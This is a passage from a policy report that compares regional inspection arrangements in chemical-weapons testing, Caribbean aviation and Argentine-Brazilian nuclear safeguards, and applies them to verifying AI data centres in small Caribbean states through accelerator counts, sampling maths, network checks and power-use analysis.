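| Kenya, Government Chemist | D | Did not enter | Did not enter | Unscored trial, 3 of 7 proved |
| Brazil, navy | D | C | C | B |
| Algeria, gendarmerie | Did not enter | B | F | Did not enter |
| South Africa, Protechnik | B | C | Withdrew | B |
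| Morocco, gendarmerie | Did not enter | Did not enter | C | C |
| Morocco, police | D | Did not enter | Did not enter | Unscored trial, 7 of 7 proved |
| Tanzania, Government Chemist | Did not enter | Did not enter | Did not enter | Unscored trial, 0 of 7 proved |

Nigeria has come furthest of the African candidates in the project. In a test that the OPCW (2025) described in March 2025, Nigeria's laboratory reported six of the eight chemicals but supplied enough data to prove only one. A year later, it reported all seven chemicals in another test and proved six (OPCW, 2026). It could qualify by getting an A in each of the next two tests, which would take until about March 2027.

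Kenya is further behind. In the test results that the OPCW (2024) published in August 2024, the Government Chemist's Department reported four chemicals and proved one. In March 2026 it again reported four but proved three. Like Nigeria, it has improved mainly at proving its findings, and reporting was one of the subjects of the 2024 course. Other laboratories may also have helped, and the tests vary in difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the British-funded training. The results do suggest that instruments were not the main obstacle. In its trial, the Tanzanian laboratory reported six of the seven chemicals but could not prove any of them.

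No Chilean laboratory entered any of the four tests. Brazil's navy laboratory rose from a D to a B and may be one of the six laboratories in the project, although the OPCW named only their countries. Brazil's army laboratory has kept its designation and helped mark the March 2025 test, so Latin America now has some expertise to share with its candidates.

The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Nigeria, Kenya listed as test sites for destructive weapons* reports that Nigeria's food and drug agency, which runs the country's laboratory in Lagos, said the OPCW had designated Nigeria after experts visited the laboratory. But Ezeh, writing in another Nigerian newspaper, reports that the team's leader said it had come to assess the laboratory for possible designation. No Nigerian laboratory was on the OPCW's list in March 2026.

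### Algeria's designation

The laboratory that qualified, Algeria's National Institute of Criminalistics and Criminology, was from outside the project. It is a forensic laboratory that belongs to the gendarmerie, a military police force. The OPCW designated it in April 2024 and calls this Africa's first designation since 2006.

Algeria took about ten years to reach this point. In 2014 it asked the OPCW to assess the institute, and OPCW experts wrote an action plan. Algerian scientists trained at a designated laboratory in Finland, according to the OPCW (2024), and in 2023 the EU paid to twin the institute with a German military laboratory. An American programme had earlier mentored the institute, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Algeria* records the institute's accreditation in several forensic fields. All of this work was separate from the British-funded project.

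The twinning came too late to explain much of the success. The two laboratories signed their agreement for a 41-month project in May 2023, according to Diplomat Magazine's *Algeria strengthens its cooperation with Germany under the banner of OPCW*. Three consecutive proficiency tests take about 17 months. To qualify by April 2024, the institute must have started the first of its three successful tests by about October 2022, seven months before the agreement.

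Algeria lost the status within two years. In March 2025 its laboratory got a B after missing one chemical, which Germany's and Spain's laboratories also missed. That August it identified six of the seven chemicals but also reported one that was not there, and it received an F. Even without the false positive it would have had a second B, one more than the rules allow. Algeria's laboratory is not on the March 2026 list, which includes suspended laboratories, so the OPCW must have withdrawn its designation, leaving Africa again with no designated laboratory.

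A region that depends on one laboratory can suddenly lose its access if that laboratory falls below the standard, which is three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good laboratory has a 70 per cent chance of an A in each test, a 20 per cent chance of a B and a 10 per cent chance of something worse. The chance of three As is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent, and the chance of two As and a B is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 29 per cent, so the laboratory would meet the standard only about 64 per cent of the time. With two such laboratories, at least one would meet it 87 per cent of the time if their results were independent. The real figure would be lower, because difficult chemicals cause many laboratories to make mistakes in the same test. Even so, Africa would do better to bring Nigeria, South Africa and Morocco up to the standard as well than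 to rely on Algeria regaining its place.

### Who can use a designated laboratory

Designated laboratories analyse samples for the OPCW, which chooses the laboratory, keeps the choice secret and requires the laboratory to maintain confidentiality. Algeria's designation therefore did not give its neighbours the right to send it samples. A sample that OPCW inspectors took in Niger while Algeria was on the list might have gone to Algiers or to Singapore, and Niger would not have known which.

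The OPCW's members already share laboratories, but worldwide rather than by region. In March 2026, 169 of its 193 members had no designated laboratory for environmental samples and relied on those of the other 24. A laboratory in the Caribbean would therefore not improve the islands' access to OPCW analyses. But when a laboratory in Algeria qualified, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said that having laboratories on every continent would make the handling of samples more transparent and objective. Governments may also find results easier to accept when the laboratories producing them are not all in rich or powerful countries.

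Small states might want a regional laboratory for samples that never reach the OPCW, such as the contents of a leaking drum at a port. Algeria could analyse these for its neighbours under ordinary agreements between governments, with or without OPCW designation. There is no public record of a neighbour sending it samples. A laboratory doing this work would need accreditation, but it would not have to find every trace chemical in an OPCW test. For the Caribbean, an agreement with an existing laboratory in Jamaica or Trinidad would probably be more sensible than seeking designation. A shared computing facility for AI checks would also need rules on who may send it work.

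So far Algeria has shared mainly its teachers. In 2024 it told the OPCW that it wanted to share its expertise within its region, and Algeria (2024) presented the designation as part of that effort. In February 2025 the institute helped to run an African course in Algiers on sampling in heavily contaminated areas, and it has supported a large chemical emergency exercise for the continent. OPCW's *Call for Nominations for a Training Course for African States Parties* (2026) invited African governments to send people to another sampling course in Algiers that April, two weeks after the list without Algeria came out.

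Laboratories don't need to be designated to teach, either. South Africa's Protechnik, which was not on the list, was due to host a two-week course in analytical skills for African chemists in June 2026. Latin American and Caribbean chemists had a similar course at Spain's designated laboratory in Madrid, even though Brazil has one in their own region.

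## Giving regional inspectors the right to work in several countries

Chemists can analyse a neighbouring country's samples in their own laboratories, but inspectors have to enter sites abroad, where they have no official authority unless a law grants it. Governments can arrange for inspectors to work across borders in three ways. They can lend one another experts from a shared roster when a state asks. They can set up a regional body that visits sites and advises the national office, which makes the decisions. Or they can set up a regional body that inspects in its own name.

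The choice affects who may enter a site, whose law applies, who is liable if something goes wrong, who keeps company secrets and who declares a breach. The table lists the usual arrangements, which governments can change in each agreement.

| | Roster | Regional adviser | Regional inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Experts whom the host state invites | Regional staff, alongside national officers | Regional inspectors, with a standing right |
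| Law | The host state's | The host state's | A treaty, with matching laws in each state |
| Liability | Host or lending state, as they agree | Mainly the national office | The regional body, often immune from lawsuits |
| Company secrets | The host's ministry and the visiting expert | The national office and the regional body | The regional body |
| Declaring a breach | The host state | The national office | The regional body for companies, governments for states |

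### Borrowing experts from a roster

CARICOM's security agency, the Implementation Agency for Crime and Security (IMPACS), is building a roster of ammunition experts. Badly stored ammunition can explode or reach criminals, and UN guidelines cover how to store and account for it. According to CARICOM IMPACS (2025), five people spent about a year on an online course in the guidelines, with mentors from the Mines Advisory Group, a charity that clears landmines. Two came from Suriname, two from Trinidad and Tobago and one from Barbados. They took their final assessments in Trinidad in late November 2025, and those who pass will join the roster. The US State Department helped pay for the project.

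The announcement gives no terms for lending these people to other countries and does not report that any have been lent. The terms matter because one trainee, Ricque Lewis, is a corporal in the Trinidad and Tobago Defence Force. If he went to check an armoury in Saint Lucia, he would be a foreign soldier on official business. The two governments would have to agree who could discipline him, who would pay for any damage, and whether he could tell his commanders what he had seen. Whatever they agreed, he would enter at Saint Lucia's invitation, and Saint Lucia would decide what to do with his advice.

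A roster therefore suits a government that wants help checking a company on its own territory. It does little to reassure the neighbours, because a government with something to hide will not ask for an expert. Experts from the host state can't provide an outside view either, so if the site were in Trinidad, only three of the five trainees would count as outsiders.

African aviation authorities have tried a larger scheme for sharing safety inspectors. In the doctoral thesis *Regional aviation safety organisations*, Ratajczyk (2014) calls the scheme simple and practical but finds that it did not solve the staff shortage. The authorities that needed help could not pay for the visits, and the region had too few qualified inspectors to lend.

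### Advice from a regional office

Aviation has the widest range of regional inspection bodies, because every country with an airport has to meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. An ICAO manual lists three possible roles for these bodies: advising states, helping them with technical work, and overseeing safety on their behalf. ICAO prefers bodies based on formal legal agreements, which commit members more firmly and make it easier to delegate work.

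The Pacific Aviation Safety Office is an advisory body. Its inspectors depend on the national regulator for access to sites. A company that objects to the regulator's decision can challenge it domestically, like any other decision by the regulator. The main legal addition is a promise of confidentiality, because the regional office now also holds the company's papers.

If a regional body only advises, each state keeps both the power to act and the responsibility for safety. ICAO's Chunyu Ding told a Caribbean legal seminar, reported by Emmanuel, that states have the primary responsibility for safety under Article 12 of the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation. Ratajczyk likewise concludes that a state can delegate work to a regional body but remains answerable to other states for the result. The disadvantage is that national offices need not act on the advice, and the Pacific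 office's members put off inspections it had recommended.

A region could begin with advice and add powers later. Ratajczyk found that regional aviation bodies tend to become more formal over time, but often slowly. ICAO had nine regional cooperation projects meant to develop into permanent organisations, and by mid-2014 only three had done so. One of those three still depended on ICAO to manage it.

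### One aviation authority for six islands

The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) shows how very small states can give inspectors real powers. It was the only one of the more than twenty regional aviation bodies Ratajczyk counted in 2014 that had replaced its members' national regulators. Its members, Grenada, Dominica, Saint Lucia, Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, together have fewer than 640,000 people.

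The six governments signed a treaty in October 2003 that created the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority and listed its powers, which include issuing licences and certificates, enforcing aviation rules, and fining those who break them. The Parliament of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority Agreement Act* (2004) then gave the treaty the force of law in Grenada.

Each parliament also passed a similar Civil Aviation Act that authorises the authority's employees to act as national safety inspectors. They may enter the buildings of the companies they inspect and stop an unsafe aircraft from flying. The same inspector can enter a hangar in Grenada under Grenadian law and one in Saint Lucia under Saint Lucian law. Because inspectors are legally domestic officials in each country, companies don't have to accept the authority of a foreign official.

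A board with one director from each state governs the authority and decides by majority vote, though the heads of government can overrule it. In a presentation on the authority, MacPhail listed its inspectors' freedom from political direction as one of its advantages. That freedom matters a good deal on small islands, where a minister may well know the airline's owner.

The treaty protects the authority better than it protects companies. Courts cannot hear a case against the authority unless it has waived its immunity in a contract, and its staff are immune for their official acts. Its archives are inviolable, so no member's police can search them for a company's documents. However, no article in the treaty obliges staff to keep company secrets, so that duty has to come from national law or staff contracts. An airline might accept this, since an inspector mostly sees its maintenance records,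 but the owner of an unreleased AI model would probably want stronger protection.

The authority can recommend rules, but its members have to adopt them. In 2010 the islands gave their regional organisation, the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, the power to legislate directly on aviation. Its assembly passed regional aviation regulations at its first working session, in March 2013. By the end of that year none of the states had promulgated them, so nobody treated them as in force.

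These delays contributed to the US Federal Aviation Administration's decision in 2020 to lower the authority's safety rating from Category 1 to Category 2, which prevents airlines under its supervision from adding routes to the United States. Searchlight's *ECCAA aims to return to Tier One status* (2022) reports the authority's explanation that some members met the standards while others were well below them. Because the members shared one regulator, the lower rating applied to all of them. Two years after the downgrade, they signed a declaration of intent to harmonise their laws and strengthen the authority's powers.

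The authority denied that the region's airports and airlines were unsafe and said the outstanding problems were regulatory, according to St Vincent Times' *SVG OECS govts take decisions aimed at restoring ECCAA's status 1 rating*. That is plausible, but the authority cannot enforce a rule that a member state has not enacted.

In 2007 and 2013, ICAO audited the authority instead of six national regulators, and the authority prepares a single plan to correct any faults. The second audit confirmed that the authority had trouble finding staff, because the local industry is too small to produce many qualified people. Fee income does not solve this problem. ICAO says its regional office has since drawn up a programme to strengthen the authority. The authority says it costs a fraction of what separate regulators would. It has an interest in saying so, but six regulators for such a small population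 would almost certainly cost more.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) verifies an arms control promise and inspects under its own authority. In November 1990, after years of rivalry and then growing trust, Argentina and Brazil agreed on a common nuclear material accounting system and began reciprocal inspections, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 they signed a treaty that created ABACC, limited both countries to peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and banned them from testing, using, making or acquiring nuclear explosive devices.

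In their request for UN observer status for ABACC, Brazil and Argentina say that the agency has international legal personality, which means that it can make its own agreements (Tropepi and Danese, 2025, *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control*). Each country names two of the four members of its governing Commission, and a Secretariat plans the inspections and evaluates the results. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear dangers, adds that ABACC can also take legal action.

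Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. Each government nominates people from its own nuclear industry, the Commission appoints them, and the Secretariat calls them in for particular missions instead of employing them permanently. During a mission they work for ABACC, not their governments.

| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Sites under ABACC's control | 50 | 25 |
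| Inspections and design checks | 91 | 82 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Inspector-days spent there | 156 | 387 |
| Own nationals on the list of inspectors | 47 | 53 |
| Own nationals called in | 28 | 27 |

These figures come from ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The 112 inspections included the 17 unannounced ones. ABACC made 61 further visits to check that sites were still built as their owners had declared. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections and had 98 inspectors on its list.

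ABACC's 543 inspector-days in 2024 would have kept only three full-time inspectors busy, at 180 working days each. The agency instead spread them over 55 people, who averaged about ten days each. Keeping specialists in their ordinary jobs avoids the idle time that troubled the Pacific aviation office. ABACC still needs a permanent core of twelve officials, six from each country, and eleven support staff.

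The work can also shift suddenly. Brazil has half as many sites as Argentina but took up 71 per cent of the inspection time, partly because one power station was moving used fuel into dry storage from April to September. ABACC had inspectors there almost continuously. The Argentine inspectors it called in therefore worked about 14 days each on average, against six for the Brazilians. A small pool would have struggled with such a surge.

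A second treaty, signed in December 1991, brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites worldwide. ABACC and the IAEA inspect jointly and share some equipment. In 2024 ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras at sites in the two countries, and its inspectors applied 1,265 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material.

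ABACC's Secretariat found no evidence of non-compliance in 2024. If it found an anomaly, the Commission would report it to the two governments, which would have to decide what to do. ABACC therefore doesn't pronounce a state guilty, even though it needs no new permission for each visit. ECCAA can fine an airline but has no comparable power over its member states.

### What small states could copy

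Argentina and Brazil are not small states. Brazil has more than 200 million people, and both countries run nuclear power stations and enrich uranium. Aviation inspection also differs from arms control. Airlines want a certificate and passengers want safe aircraft, so an aviation inspector usually expects to find mistakes, whereas an arms inspector has to consider that a government may be hiding something.

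The Eastern Caribbean's legal method would transfer best. A treaty can create a regional AI inspectorate, and matching national laws can make its staff domestic inspectors in each state. The method does not need a large population or special industry, and it already works in the islands. But it depends on each parliament passing its law and keeping it up to date.

Part-time inspectors, like ABACC's, would also suit a region with few sites. But most of ABACC's inspectors come from the nuclear industries of Argentina and Brazil, and the Caribbean has no comparable industry in large AI data centres. It would have to find specialists in universities, telecommunications companies or the armed forces. Some of the best candidates might work for the operator or its competitors, and that conflict of interest would make them hard to use.

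Mutual inspection is the hardest part of the arrangement between Argentina and Brazil to transfer. Argentina accepts Brazilian inspectors and can inspect Brazil's sites in return. If Trinidad and Tobago had the only large AI data centres in its region, it would open them to inspectors from Barbados and Grenada but have nothing to inspect in return. A regional agreement would have to offer the host state some other benefit, such as easier access to accelerators or to customers who want proof that a site follows the rules.

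### The sovereignty objection

A government might object that the power to enter private property is part of what makes it a government, and that it should not give this power to foreigners. MacPhail's presentation listed the need for states to "relinquish part of their sovereignty" first among the challenges.

The objection is stronger for a small host state than for a large one. If AI rules followed the aviation model, the host would remain responsible for a data centre while others decided how to inspect it. A company that lost money through an inspector's mistake might be unable to sue the regional body and would complain to the host's ministers instead. The inspectors could also come from a neighbour that wanted the same investors. Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago are both courting AI companies, so either might suspect the other's inspectors of passing information to their own government.

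Supporters can reply that states already delegate such powers. Six Caribbean states let one authority inspect their airlines, and the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept OPCW inspectors. States have accepted more intrusive arrangements where much more was at stake. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy sites are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Ratajczyk argues that, legally, a state that delegates inspection gives up the exercise of the power but keeps the power itself.

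These examples show that delegation is lawful and fairly common, but every state in them received something in return. The islands got a regulator they could not have afforded separately, and Argentina and Brazil each gained access to a rival's nuclear programme. A government hoping to attract a data centre might fear that inspections would drive the investor elsewhere. It would have less to fear if the countries competing for the data centre accepted the same inspections, or if the country supplying the accelerators required them.

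### If the host state refuses entry

Suppose Trinidad and Tobago, Jamaica, Barbados and Grenada agree to inspect AI data centres together, and one of the sites proposed for Trinidad is running. A regional team gives notice of a visit. The Trinidadian government refuses to let the team in, saying the operator is doing confidential work for a foreign customer.

Under a roster, this government has done nothing unlawful by withdrawing its invitation, because the experts go only where a government invites them. Jamaica may be suspicious, but the government has not broken a promise.

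An advisory body would at least have a programme of recommended visits, and its yearly report could record that this visit did not take place. Trinidad's national office would still decide whether the visit went ahead. The record of a postponed visit would be the same whether the reason was a shortage of escorts or a forbidden training run.

If the agreement followed the Eastern Caribbean model, the refusal would break both the treaty and Trinidadian law. But the police who could let the inspectors in answer to the government that refused them entry, so the inspectorate would have to turn to arbitration. Under the Eastern Caribbean treaty, each side in a two-party dispute appoints one arbitrator and the two sides together choose a third. A reluctant state can take 30 days to name its arbitrator and then hold up agreement on the third for another 30. The other side must wait until then to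 ask the chief justice of the regional supreme court to make the appointment.

The tribunal's decision is final and binding, but the treaty sets no deadline for it. A delay of two months or more would be tolerable in a dispute over fees, but it could give a data centre operator time to finish a training run, move it abroad or delete the records.

ABACC would have more ways to respond if a country turned its inspectors away. Its Commission would inform both governments, and the cameras and seals already on site might show what had happened while the inspectors were kept out. The country whose inspectors had been refused could close its own sites to the other's inspectors. The IAEA could also report the matter to the UN Security Council. The Caribbean team could likewise inform governments and use cameras and seals, but Barbados and Grenada would have no data centres to close to inspectors,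 and no international AI inspectorate exists to take up the case.

The refusal weakens the sovereignty objection, because a government determined to keep inspectors out can still do so under any of the three forms. The main effect of a treaty is that keeping them out would break the government's word. For the same reason, delegation gives neighbours only limited assurance, since a right of entry does little if the host government will not enforce it. Outside pressure may work better. After the United States downgraded their aviation authority, Eastern Caribbean heads of government held a special meeting and agreed on measures to recover the rating. For AI, the governments that license accelerator exports are in the best position to apply similar pressure.

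### Clauses for a regional AI inspection agreement

Baker recommends that states build an initial, incomplete system for verifying AI rules, with legal powers that allow them to close the gaps later. He points out that the strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. A group of small states could follow the same course with an agreement that covers the largest sites first. It would need at least these clauses, in which the time limits are only suggestions:

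1. Sites. The agreement would define which data centres it covers, for example by their electricity supply or number of accelerators, and oblige operators to declare them. A majority of members could adjust the threshold in an annex. Amending the Eastern Caribbean aviation treaty takes the consent of every member, which would be too slow for technology that changes every year.
2. National law. A state would become a full member only when its own inspection law was in force. A law that had passed but still awaited proclamation, like Trinidad and Tobago's biological weapons act, would not count.
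3. Entry. Members would approve a list of inspectors in advance and give them visas and customs clearance for their equipment. A government could strike a name off the list between inspections but not when the team was at the airport. The agreement would fix a notice period and allow some unannounced visits.
4. The operator's consent. Each host state would write the right of inspection into the operator's licence and its contract before construction. Trinidad and Tobago could still do this, because its memorandums of July 2026 approve no project.
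5. Company secrets. The agreement would list what inspectors may see, copy and take away. Inspectors would have to declare any work for the operator or its competitors, and every member would punish leaks as a crime, wherever they occurred.
6. Liability. The regional body could keep its immunity in national courts, but only if it carried insurance and accepted arbitration of companies' claims. The agreement would also state who pays if an inspector damages equipment or interrupts a customer's work.
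7. Findings. The team would send its factual report to all members at the same time. The national authority could fine a company, while the members would decide together whether a state had broken the agreement. The accused state could speak but not vote.
8. Refusal. A refusal that lasted more than 24 hours would itself count as a finding. The operator would have to preserve its records, and the members would inform the governments that had licensed the export of the accelerators. A standing arbitrator, appointed before any dispute, would rule within two weeks.
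9. Leaving. A state that wanted to leave would give a year's notice and accept inspections until the year was over. The Eastern Caribbean aviation treaty has no article on withdrawal. Without one in an AI agreement, a government might claim that it could leave on the day the inspectors arrived.

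## What a regional team could check at an AI data centre

If Trinidad and Tobago had joined such an agreement and the 150 MW data centre an American company has proposed there were running, the treaty would give a regional team access to it. As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet carried out an inspection of this kind, but researchers have sketched the steps. The team would look for large sites, receive a declaration from each operator, count the accelerators, check how they are networked, read the usage records, and test whether the actual workload matches the declared one.

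*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the American research organisation RAND, describes four ways an operator could cheat. The operator could lie about a computing job, declare a forbidden job and hope that nobody noticed, run a secret job on declared accelerators, or use accelerators that nobody knew about. A sensible cheat would choose the method that inspectors were least likely to catch, so counting accelerators accurately cannot make up for weak checks on workloads.

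### Finding the sites

A regional team could gather some evidence without the operator's permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that commercial satellites can show objects less than a metre across, such as cooling units, and that infrared images show heat. Customs records show who imports accelerators, and electricity records show who uses the power. A 150 MW site would be hard to hide on a small island, since it would use several times as much electricity as all of Grenada.

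Smaller sites are harder to find. Five thousand accelerators need only 7 to 10 MW, about as much as a large factory. An operator could also hide a site by building it inside a power station or pumping its heat into the sea. In Trinidad, a data centre on an industrial estate could be hard to pick out in an infrared image because the methanol and ammonia plants there are also hot. Searching only for huge buildings may not be enough, because companies may be able to split one model's training across several sites with little loss of efficiency, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume as a precaution in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

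This search needs patience more than rare skills. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 tools of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, with possible AI equivalents. It rates a database of news, company announcements and shipping records as one of the easiest to copy. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on their database, so one analyst could probably monitor the whole Caribbean. Cheating would show up as a mismatch, such as a large electricity customer with no obvious product.

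Baker and colleagues also suggest visiting data centres during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear sites, to check that the plans show every room. Local civil engineers could do this, and in Trinidad there is still time to arrange it.

### Receiving the declaration

States send the IAEA an itemised list of the nuclear material at each site. Krawec's equivalent for AI would list accelerators, ordinary processors, servers, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. She thinks this is unlikely to happen soon because no international body can demand such lists. A regional agreement could give its inspectors the power to demand them, at least for sites in the member states.

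The site's list of accelerators would need to give each one's serial number, model, hall, rack and position. If an accelerator uses 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts, including its share of servers, network and cooling, the 150 MW site holds between 75,000 (150,000 ÷ 2.0) and about 107,000 (150,000 ÷ 1.4). Those power figures roughly fit the Nvidia accelerators that companies installed from 2023 to 2025. Newer ones use more power, and at 3 kilowatts each the site would hold only 50,000.

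Once inspectors know which accelerator model is installed, they can compare the power the declared accelerators should use with the power the site draws. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends this check for undeclared accelerators.

An operator's list of its accelerators would go out of date quickly. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use figures from one of Meta's large training runs, in which hardware failed about once every 50,000 accelerator-hours. At that rate, 75,000 accelerators would have 36 failures a day. If one failure in five led to a replacement, the operator would swap more than 200 accelerators a month, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Unless the operator logged every swap, inspectors would keep finding honest errors in the list and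 could not tell them from deliberate ones.

A regional team could use the IAEA's accounting method, in which the last count, plus arrivals, minus departures, should equal the present count. Suppose a site had 75,000 accelerators, received 2,000 and removed 500. If inspectors then found only 75,900 instead of the expected 76,500, the operator would have to explain where the other 600 had gone. Customs officers could confirm the arrivals, and the team could do the rest with an ordinary database.

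### Counting and identifying accelerators

Inspectors could begin in-person counts almost immediately with current technology, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study. MIRI wants governments to halt or limit AI development, so it has an interest in showing that verification can work. But this claim is modest, since inspectors can count racks by walking past them and read a serial number once a technician has opened the server.

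The team would have to check a random sample of serial numbers, because reading every one would take too long. If two people need ten minutes for each accelerator, three pairs would need more than 500 eight-hour days to check 75,000.

Let *p* be the share of accelerators that the operator has declared wrongly, perhaps because the slot is empty or holds a different model. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one wrong entry is therefore:

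1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for *n* gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Share wrongly declared | Number at a site of 75,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time for three pairs of inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,750 | 59 | Half a day |
| 1% | 750 | 299 | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 75 | 2,995 | 21 days |

The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the site. A sample of 299 works as well for 107,000 accelerators as for 75,000, which helps a small team. But smaller errors take longer to find, and looking for errors of 0.1 per cent would take more than the 20 days that the earlier staffing example allowed each specialist for a whole inspection, including the report.

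If an operator had misdeclared 1 per cent of the accelerators, inspectors making 299 checks would catch it 19 times out of 20. That 95 per cent is the chance of detection, so finding nothing wrong does not mean that the list is 95 per cent accurate.

The formula assumes that every accelerator on the list is equally likely to be chosen, and that the operator cannot predict the choice or close off part of the building. Suppose inspectors check every accelerator in five racks of 72 to save walking. That is 360 accelerators, more than the required 299. But if the operator has put all its wrong entries in 1 per cent of the racks, the chance of picking at least one of those racks is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. If the wrong entries are in a hall that the operator has closed to protect a customer's secrets, the chance is zero. The team should therefore draw its sample on the day, from the whole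 list, and treat a closed hall as a refusal of entry.

Sampling from a list also can't find accelerators that aren't on it. To find those, inspectors have to walk through every room with the building plans and compare the site's power use with the declaration.

An operator could copy a chip's label or alter the software that reports its serial number, so a better test uses the secret number that manufacturers build into some chips. The team sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it using the secret number, which stays inside the chip. The team would need the manufacturer's records to check the signature. MIRI points out that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret from current chips, so the test would not be conclusive.

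Seals on the server racks, like those ABACC uses for nuclear material, would save work on later visits because the team could concentrate on the racks whose seals had been broken.

### Why a perfect count is not enough

Even a perfect inventory would not show whether a site was training a model or answering users, because the same accelerators can do both.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises as too static. If each accelerator performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, an older chip, might manage in practice, the whole site would reach the threshold in about four days. If inspectors came twice a year, an operator could train such a model between visits and have the site answering users'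 questions again by the time they returned.

### Checking the network

Accelerators that train one large model together have to exchange results constantly, which requires very fast links. Answering users' questions requires less communication between them, because a small group of accelerators can usually handle each question. Inspectors can therefore learn something about what a site can do by examining its cables and switches.

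MIRI suggests limiting the bandwidth between groups of accelerators. An agreement might, for example, allow each rack of 72 accelerators only two fast cables to the rest of the site. In a typical training cluster, every accelerator has its own fast link, so an inspector who found 72 cables would have reason to question the operator. A network engineer could check the cables with the operator's plans and a torch. Caribbean telecoms companies employ such engineers, although few of them will have seen a network this fast.

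The operator could plug the cables back in after the visit. Seals over the unused ports or devices that record traffic continuously would show this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists bandwidth monitors among the instruments that inspectors could add to existing data centres. The board notes that these monitors cannot reveal the content of a computation. Companies are also finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works in 2026 might not work a few years later.

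### Reading the usage records

Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses, on which accelerators, and with how much power and bandwidth, because they need these records for billing. Ansari classes the records as usable now, although they cover only one company at a time. An operator could doctor its logs, so the team should compare them with records kept by others.

The most useful check is to compare the site's electricity use with the operator's sales records. Suppose that the site's 75,000 accelerators use 2 kilowatts each when busy and 0.6 when idle. Together they have 54 million accelerator-hours available in a 30-day month, and the operator's records show that customers bought 40 million. The site should then have used 40 × 2 + 14 × 0.6 = 88.4 gigawatt-hours. If the electricity company supplied 108, the supposedly idle accelerators were probably working.

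This comparison is good at catching large lies. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent of the site's full consumption, or 5.4 gigawatt-hours, the operator could run about 5,400 accelerators all month without being noticed. These would reach the EU's threshold in less than eight weeks. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of advanced accelerators for several months, so a violation they would consider large could fit within this margin of error. Better meters on individual racks would shrink the margin, but someone would have to make them, install them and protect them from tampering.

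If the site had its own power station, the operator would keep the electricity records too, so the team would need its own meter or the gas supplier's figures.

Inspectors could also interview staff and give them a confidential way to report violations. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among the methods states could use soonest. These programmes would be less effective in Trinidad than at an AI company's headquarters, because local staff would mostly maintain the building and the people who chose the workload would work abroad. Anonymity is also harder to protect on an island where a few dozen people work at the site.

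### Telling training from inference

An accelerator's power use follows patterns that depend on the job, and several research groups have trained software to recognise them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports 98.2 per cent accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work on several generations of Nvidia hardware. The method adds almost no overhead because it uses measurements the accelerators already report, but an operator who controls the accelerators could falsify them.

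To avoid that problem, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current with a probe outside the chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples from one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, but said these were not a comprehensive test against a determined cheat.

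An accuracy of 97 per cent would still produce false alarms on site. Suppose inspectors take one reading from each of 299 accelerators, and 3 per cent of readings are wrong whether the accelerator is training or doing inference. At a site that does only inference, as declared, about nine accelerators would appear to be training, give or take three.

| Share of accelerators secretly training | Accelerators involved, of 75,000 | Readings that look like training, of 299 |
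|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 |
| 1% | 750 | 12 |
| 10% | 7,500 | 37 |

Inspectors would notice the last case but could not reliably tell the middle one from an honest site. The calculation also assumes that a method tested on one chip in a laboratory works as well in a crowded data centre. Ansari complained in April 2026 that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. An agreement would need those rates before governments could accuse anyone based on power readings.

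Even when it is correct, this kind of sorting can't show which model an operator trained, what data it was trained on, or whether it had passed its safety tests, so Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse for most rules.

### Dedicated verification hardware

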